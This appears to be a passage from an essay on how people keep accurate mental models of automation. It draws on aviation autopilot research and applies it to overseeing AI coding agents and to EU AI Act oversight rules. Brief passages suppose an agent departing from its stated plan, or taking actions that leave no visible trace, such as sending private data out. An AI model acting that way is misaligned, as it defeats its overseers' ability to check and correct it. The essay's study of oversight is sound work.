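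In related work the same year, Bansal and colleagues replaced the AI with a more accurate version. If the new version made mistakes in cases that the old one had handled correctly, the workers' experience misled them, and the combined performance of workers and AI could fall even though the AI had improved. These experiments used artificial tasks and systems far simpler than today's agents, so the size of the effects may not carry over. But they show that an update can make a good mental model less accurate without adding a feature or mode.

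### Does the argument depend on AI being weak?

The first of Endsley's ironies is out of date. In 2023, she argued that ChatGPT could only rephrase stored information and predict likely words, and that AI still coped poorly with novel situations. Current systems solve novel problems, and programmers give them whole tasks to plan, carry out and test.

Her argument about mental models still holds, because it doesn't depend on AI being weak. A highly capable system that learned from data has rules no easier to read than a poor one's, and its users still have to learn from experience and keep up with new versions.

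Better AI weakens one reason for worrying about whether overseers understand it. Endsley wants people to understand AI partly so that they can correct its mistakes. If those mistakes become rare, a wrong mental model will cause trouble less often.

But the operator may also be less ready when a mistake does occur. Endsley calls this the "automation conundrum". As a system automates more and becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it are less likely to be aware of critical information and able to take over. She counts a system as more automated if it performs more functions, works for longer, takes over more of the decisions or handles longer sequences of tasks. An agent that works alone for hours fits this description well. Total harm falls only if failures become rarer faster than operators become less able to deal with them. In aviation, accidents fell despite these problems.

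Endsley also words her claim more strongly than her premises support. They explain why a learned system is harder to understand than one with written rules, but they don't establish that learned systems get harder to understand as they become more intelligent, and she gives no direct comparison. A more capable agent might be easier to predict if it more often does what its user meant. But it might also make only rare and peculiar mistakes, which Bansal's results suggest would be hard to learn.

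### Simple to use, harder to oversee

A complicated AI system can still be simple to use. Jinglu Jiang and colleagues (2023) give the example of a self-driving car, which has more sensors and diagnostic parts than a traditional car but can be much simpler to operate. The same distinction between system and operational complexity applies to the automatic gearbox.

The argument works well for a passenger who never has to take over, but less well for a driver who does, because the driver needs to know when the car is likely to fail. In her Tesla study, Endsley found that with the car doing much of the steering, the driver intervened at separate moments instead of controlling it continuously, and had to make new and more complex decisions.

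Users might avoid having to learn the modes by telling an agent in plain language what they want and what it must not do. But Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, such instructions affect what the model tries to do without changing what the program allows. Typing "never delete anything" is therefore a request, and doesn't block deletion as a rule would. A user who doesn't know the difference may think they have more protection than they do.

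Communicating with AI systems in plain language also creates uncertainty. Some beginners in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* gave the agent only the first step of a task, planning to continue from there, but the agent treated that step as the whole task. According to Endsley, fluent, confident answers can also hide the cues people use to judge reliability, such as the information's source.

A better reason for optimism is that people can often check the result without understanding how the agent produced it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.9% of respondents reviewed the agent's changes by hand, and programmers can also test the finished code. Checking works less well for actions that leave no trace in the code, such as sending private data to another company. An overseer therefore needs a good mental model more when much of the possible harm would not be visible in the result, or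 when they would see it too late.

### What EU law will require overseers to understand

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of this understanding. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Providers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can properly understand their relevant capacities and limitations, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Overseers must also be able to monitor a system for anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware that they may be tempted to rely on it too much. They must be able to override or stop it.

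These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

Article 14 doesn't require overseers to understand a model's inner workings, so a provider can comply even if the model is opaque. But knowing a system's capacities and limitations includes knowing how they differ between modes and what an update has changed. The article sets no test of this knowledge, and asking overseers whether they have it would be a poor substitute for one. In a meta-analysis of 37 studies, Endsley found that people's ratings of their situation awareness correlated very poorly with objective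 measures of it.

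## What reduces the problem, and at what cost?

Changing a system's logic, how engineers design it, what it displays, or what its operators know can help operators understand it better. Vakil and Hansman (1998), in *Applying a Common Conceptual Model Approach to Vertical Navigation Automation*, ranked the options for aircraft by cost. New procedures cost little, new training costs somewhat more, better displays are expensive, and changes to the automation itself are very expensive. They expected manufacturers to redesign the automation only when new functions required it. The industry therefore has a strong reason to try new procedures and training first, even when the automation's logic causes the confusion.

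### Cutting paths from a mode transition

In their handbook, Endsley and Jones advise designers to resist adding features, keep the logic consistent across modes and use as few logic branches as possible. Consistency helps because operators can apply a rule they learned in one mode to another.

A transition from the 1998 paper shows what this involves. The autopilot can enter Vertical Speed mode by three routes:

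- the pilot presses the Vertical Speed button
- the pilot changes the selected altitude while the aircraft is levelling off
- the aircraft loses the glide slope signal while following it

If each event and each required mode counts as a condition, there are five conditions, two extra branches and one end state. The path-counting formula from the aviation research then gives 5 + 2 + 1 = 8. Vakil and Hansman point out that a pilot has to check at most two conditions at once, so no single route is hard to follow. Remembering that all three routes exist is probably harder.

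Designers can remove the altitude route. On the 737 and the A320, changing the selected altitude during a level-off makes the aircraft stop levelling off and hold its current vertical speed. Some pilots told Vakil and Hansman that this caused trouble when they approached the glide slope from above. The aircraft began to level off, the pilot entered a new altitude, and the aircraft then descended too slowly to reach the glide slope. The 757, 767 and 777 finish levelling off at the original altitude. Copying this behaviour would remove two conditions and a branch, lowering the score from 8 to 5, but a pilot who receives a new altitude during the level-off would have to command that change separately.

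The glide slope route is harder to remove because the signal can fail whether or not the designers have planned for it. They could make the autopilot disconnect when the signal fails, which would leave the button as the only route and give a score of 2, but the pilot would then have to take over close to the ground.

Consistency has drawbacks too. If the pilot of an early A320 moved the selected altitude from below the descending aircraft to above it, the aircraft could change mode and climb toward the new altitude, so an accidental turn of the knob could cause a large change in pitch and power. Later A320s always switch to Vertical Speed and stay on their current path. In simulator tests, they did so however fast the pilot turned the knob, whereas the 737's response depended on how fast the pilot turned it. The A320's rule is easier to learn and gives a smoother flight, but it leaves the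 aircraft descending away from the selected altitude, with nothing set to level it off before it reaches the ground.

### Does a varied job need a complicated machine?

The main objection to cutting features comes from the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety (1956), which holds that a regulator needs enough different responses to handle the disturbances it faces. In the simplest case, no single response turns two different disturbances into the same outcome. A regulator with R responses and D possible disturbances then can't reduce the number of outcomes below D/R. With 12 disturbances and three responses, at least four outcomes remain, so the regulator will sometimes fail if only one of them is acceptable.

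The law applies to the operator and the machine together, so if designers remove a response from the machine, the operator may have to supply it. For example, Vakil and Hansman sketched an autopilot with no separate modes, only a target path and a target speed. Pitch always controls the path, and thrust always controls the speed. They describe it as having "high predictability and low capability". The pilot has to break the flight into short steps and keep the aircraft within its speed limits.

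But a system can produce many responses from a few rules. Their other sketch replaces modes with a ranked list of goals. One version puts protection against unsafe flight first, followed by the pilot's manual inputs, limits the pilot has set, a specific target, then the programmed route. The pilot can climb to a new altitude without a separate climb mode by setting climb thrust and an altitude limit, and the aircraft levels off at that limit. The researchers worried, though, that simple goals might combine in ways pilots would find hard to manage, and they didn't test either design.

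Ashby's law is a good argument against cutting features indiscriminately, but it doesn't justify every branch in an existing system. The 737's different responses to one turn of a knob add variety without helping a pilot deal with any more situations. Designers need to ask which disturbance each branch handles, and who will handle it if they remove the branch.

### Removing complexity or hiding it

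Designers can also keep the branches but hide them from the operator. One proposal would let pilots program an aircraft in the language of air traffic control, so that a climb would take a single instruction. But an aircraft can climb quickly by giving up speed, or more slowly while maintaining it, and if the pilot doesn't choose between these, the designers have to choose in advance. This makes the aircraft simpler to use, and it works well as long as the designers' choice suits the situation.

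Hidden logic can also make a reasonable action counterproductive. In July 1996, an MD-11 was levelling off near Westerly, Rhode Island, when the first officer made seven adjustments to the wheel that sets the rate of descent. Each adjustment prevented the autopilot from levelling off for the next two seconds, and the aircraft descended through its assigned altitude. The captain then pulled the nose up steeply, injuring four people, one of them seriously. The autopilot was working as designed, but US investigators learned that the airline's operations and training staff hadn't known about the delay.

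Logic that normally spares operators trouble can have the same effect. Some warning systems for windshear (a sudden change in wind) suppress alerts while the wing flaps are moving, because the changing airflow can cause false alarms. In July 1994, a DC-9 met severe windshear at Charlotte, North Carolina, while its flaps were moving, and the system withheld the warning for seven seconds. Vakil and Hansman list the delay as a contributing factor in the crash that followed. For the crew, the absence of an alert could mean either that there was no windshear or that the system was suppressing the warning.

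Operators also face hidden complexity again when automation loses something it depends on. While the glide slope signal lasts, the crew sees a steady descent to the runway and can ignore the fallback logic. If the signal fails and the aircraft reverts to Vertical Speed, the crew must recognise the new mode and work out where the descent will end. To do that, they need to know at least what the automation has been doing and what it has stopped doing.

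### Writing the pilot's model before the software

Engineers usually build a system first, and others then write training material to explain it, so operators have to learn any awkward behaviour in the software. Vakil and Hansman proposed reversing this order, which they call the Operator Directed Process.

Designers first work out what the system has to do in service. With help from pilots, they then write an "automation model", an account of the system in terms that operators can use. It has to explain every behaviour that matters in operation, including in emergencies. Training material and procedures come from this model, and the software specification comes from the training material. If engineers can't build what the model describes, they have to change the model and check that it is still teachable. Finally, regulators compare the finished system with the model, the training material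 and the technical specification.

A feature that nobody can explain clearly should cause problems at the design stage, when changing it is still cheap. The model also records why the system works as it does, so later engineers are less likely to break the system's consistency by accident. The process takes pilots' and trainers' time early in a project, and it may require designers to drop useful functions. It can't help much with aircraft already in service.

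The researchers tried the process on a handheld device that doctors used to record charges for treating patients. They modelled the device on a stack of paper billing cards, which the doctors already understood. When programmers found a situation that the design didn't cover, such as a doctor editing a box that had scrolled off the screen, they referred it to an engineer who worked closely with the doctors. The team also fixed errors it found while writing the manual, instead of documenting them.

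Eleven doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital used the device for two weeks. All of them considered a ten-minute training session adequate, and about 90% of those who responded found the device easy to use. But the trial didn't compare it with a device built in the usual way, and the doctors received the handheld computer as payment. The team also didn't fully follow its own process, because it used storyboards of the screens to guide the software and left the formal training material until late in the project. The researchers concluded that the automation model mattered most and that the training material was less important than they had expected, at least for a small system.

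The trial shows that a team can design a simple product around its users' mental model. It provides little evidence about autopilots, because a billing device doesn't change modes on its own or require anyone to take over in an emergency. The process also didn't stop features from accumulating. When doctors asked for a way to record several charges for one day, the team extended the model to allow it.

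### Showing what will happen next

Where complicated logic has to stay, a display can show the operator some of its consequences. Vakil and Hansman built a side-on view of the flight path that showed the current mode, the modes the autopilot would probably enter next, and the aircraft's predicted path. Pilots already had a moving map of their horizontal route but no equivalent for height, although 70% of the difficult transitions in the researchers' survey involved height or speed.

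Eight airline pilots watched simulated flights with and without the display while doing an unrelated balancing task. They pressed a button whenever they thought something had gone wrong. The table shows how their average performance changed with the display.

| Simulated problem | Change with the display | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| Climb too steep to maintain speed | Noticed 60.6 seconds sooner | 95% |
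| Descent that exceeds the speed limit | Noticed 40.3 seconds sooner | 95% |
| Loss of the glide slope signal | Noticed 17.2 seconds sooner | 80% |
| Strong winds on a programmed path | Noticed 4.7 seconds sooner | Not significant |
| Sudden climb after early lowering of the flaps | Noticed 0.8 seconds later | Not significant |
| Failure to level off | 45.8 feet less deviation | Not significant |
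| Wrong altitude entered by the other pilot | 117.1 feet more deviation | Not significant |

The two clear gains came where the green line showed a problem before it happened. The display helped less when pilots could already get the same information elsewhere. For example, they noticed the failure to level off on the ordinary altitude display, and they saw the other pilot enter the wrong altitude. Pilots' explanations of what had happened also improved across all the scenarios, at a 90% confidence level.

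This evidence is encouraging but limited, because there were only eight volunteers and they were watching instead of flying. The pilots also rated the display as useful for a wide range of tasks, including some where it made no measurable difference. Six of them wanted it to show terrain as well, and two wanted weather. Each request is sensible, but meeting them all could lead to complexity creep in the display itself.

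Later research on transparency, which means showing operators what a system perceives, is doing and will do next, has found broadly similar results. In 2022, Koen van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments and found that transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance, without adding mental workload, when people supervised a system or responded to its proposals. Transparency is a promising remedy, but the results varied with the task, the type of system and how well designers had built the information into the main display, so each design needs its own test.

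Advance notice of what the automation will do is also harder to provide for AI agents. An autopilot's next mode depends on written rules, so a display can calculate it if the aircraft's situation develops as expected. A coding agent can show a plan before it starts work, which gives the user something to check. But the plan is another output of the model, and the agent may later depart from it.

### Training people and correcting their models

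If neither the automation's logic nor its display changes, operators have to compensate. On some MD-80 aircraft, changing the speed setting could make the autopilot drop out of Altitude Hold, and the aircraft would slowly drift from its altitude. Pilots learned to press the Altitude Hold button again after every speed change. This simple step solved the problem but gave them another rule to remember. Some airlines went further and told pilots not to use the automated vertical navigation system at all, which avoided its complexity but gave up its benefits.

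Training can go beyond such workarounds. Vakil and Hansman distinguish teaching pilots to operate a system from teaching them to understand it. A memorised procedure works in the situation it was written for, but pilots can't easily adapt it to an unfamiliar one. Vakil and Hansman suggest using recorded flights to find the modes that pilots rarely encounter, then having pilots practise those modes in a simulator, perhaps with a different programme for each pilot. This would take simulator time, and trainers can only teach the behaviour they know about.

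AI developers can also offer explanations, but users may keep a wrong mental model despite them. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites a 2021 finding on this by Druce and colleagues, who were working on a US defence research programme on explainable AI. They also concluded that explanations need to fit the situation closely. In experiments published the same year, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had more encouraging results in 2023. In five experiments, 731 people worked through mazes with help from a simulated AI, and explanations could reduce overreliance if they made the AI's answers easier to check. Bansal's and Vasconcelos's teams both studied whether people relied on particular answers, so their results don't show that explanations correct a mistaken model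 of the whole system.

Even an accurate model can go out of date. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that AI agents weaken the assumptions behind them. An agent that stores memories can behave differently from one week to the next without a declared update. The researchers suggest introducing agents in stages, remeasuring their normal behaviour during service, and deciding in advance when old test results expire.

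These measures test the system, but its users need retesting too. Richard and colleagues say that an operator's presence doesn't guarantee oversight, because opaque and changing agents erode the operator's mental model. They leave testing supervision to later research, partly because nobody can judge whether people rely on a system too much without knowing how well it performs. It therefore makes sense to measure the new version's performance before retesting its users.

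Developers could test whether users understand an update by picking cases in which the old and new versions behave differently and asking users to predict what the new one will do. This would be more informative than asking users whether they understand the update, since people judge their own situation awareness poorly. Few developers could run such a test for every release of a product that changes as often as Claude Code, but they could reserve it for updates that change permissions, modes or actions that are hard to undo. Releasing updates less often would also give users more time to learn each version, but known faults would remain for longer.
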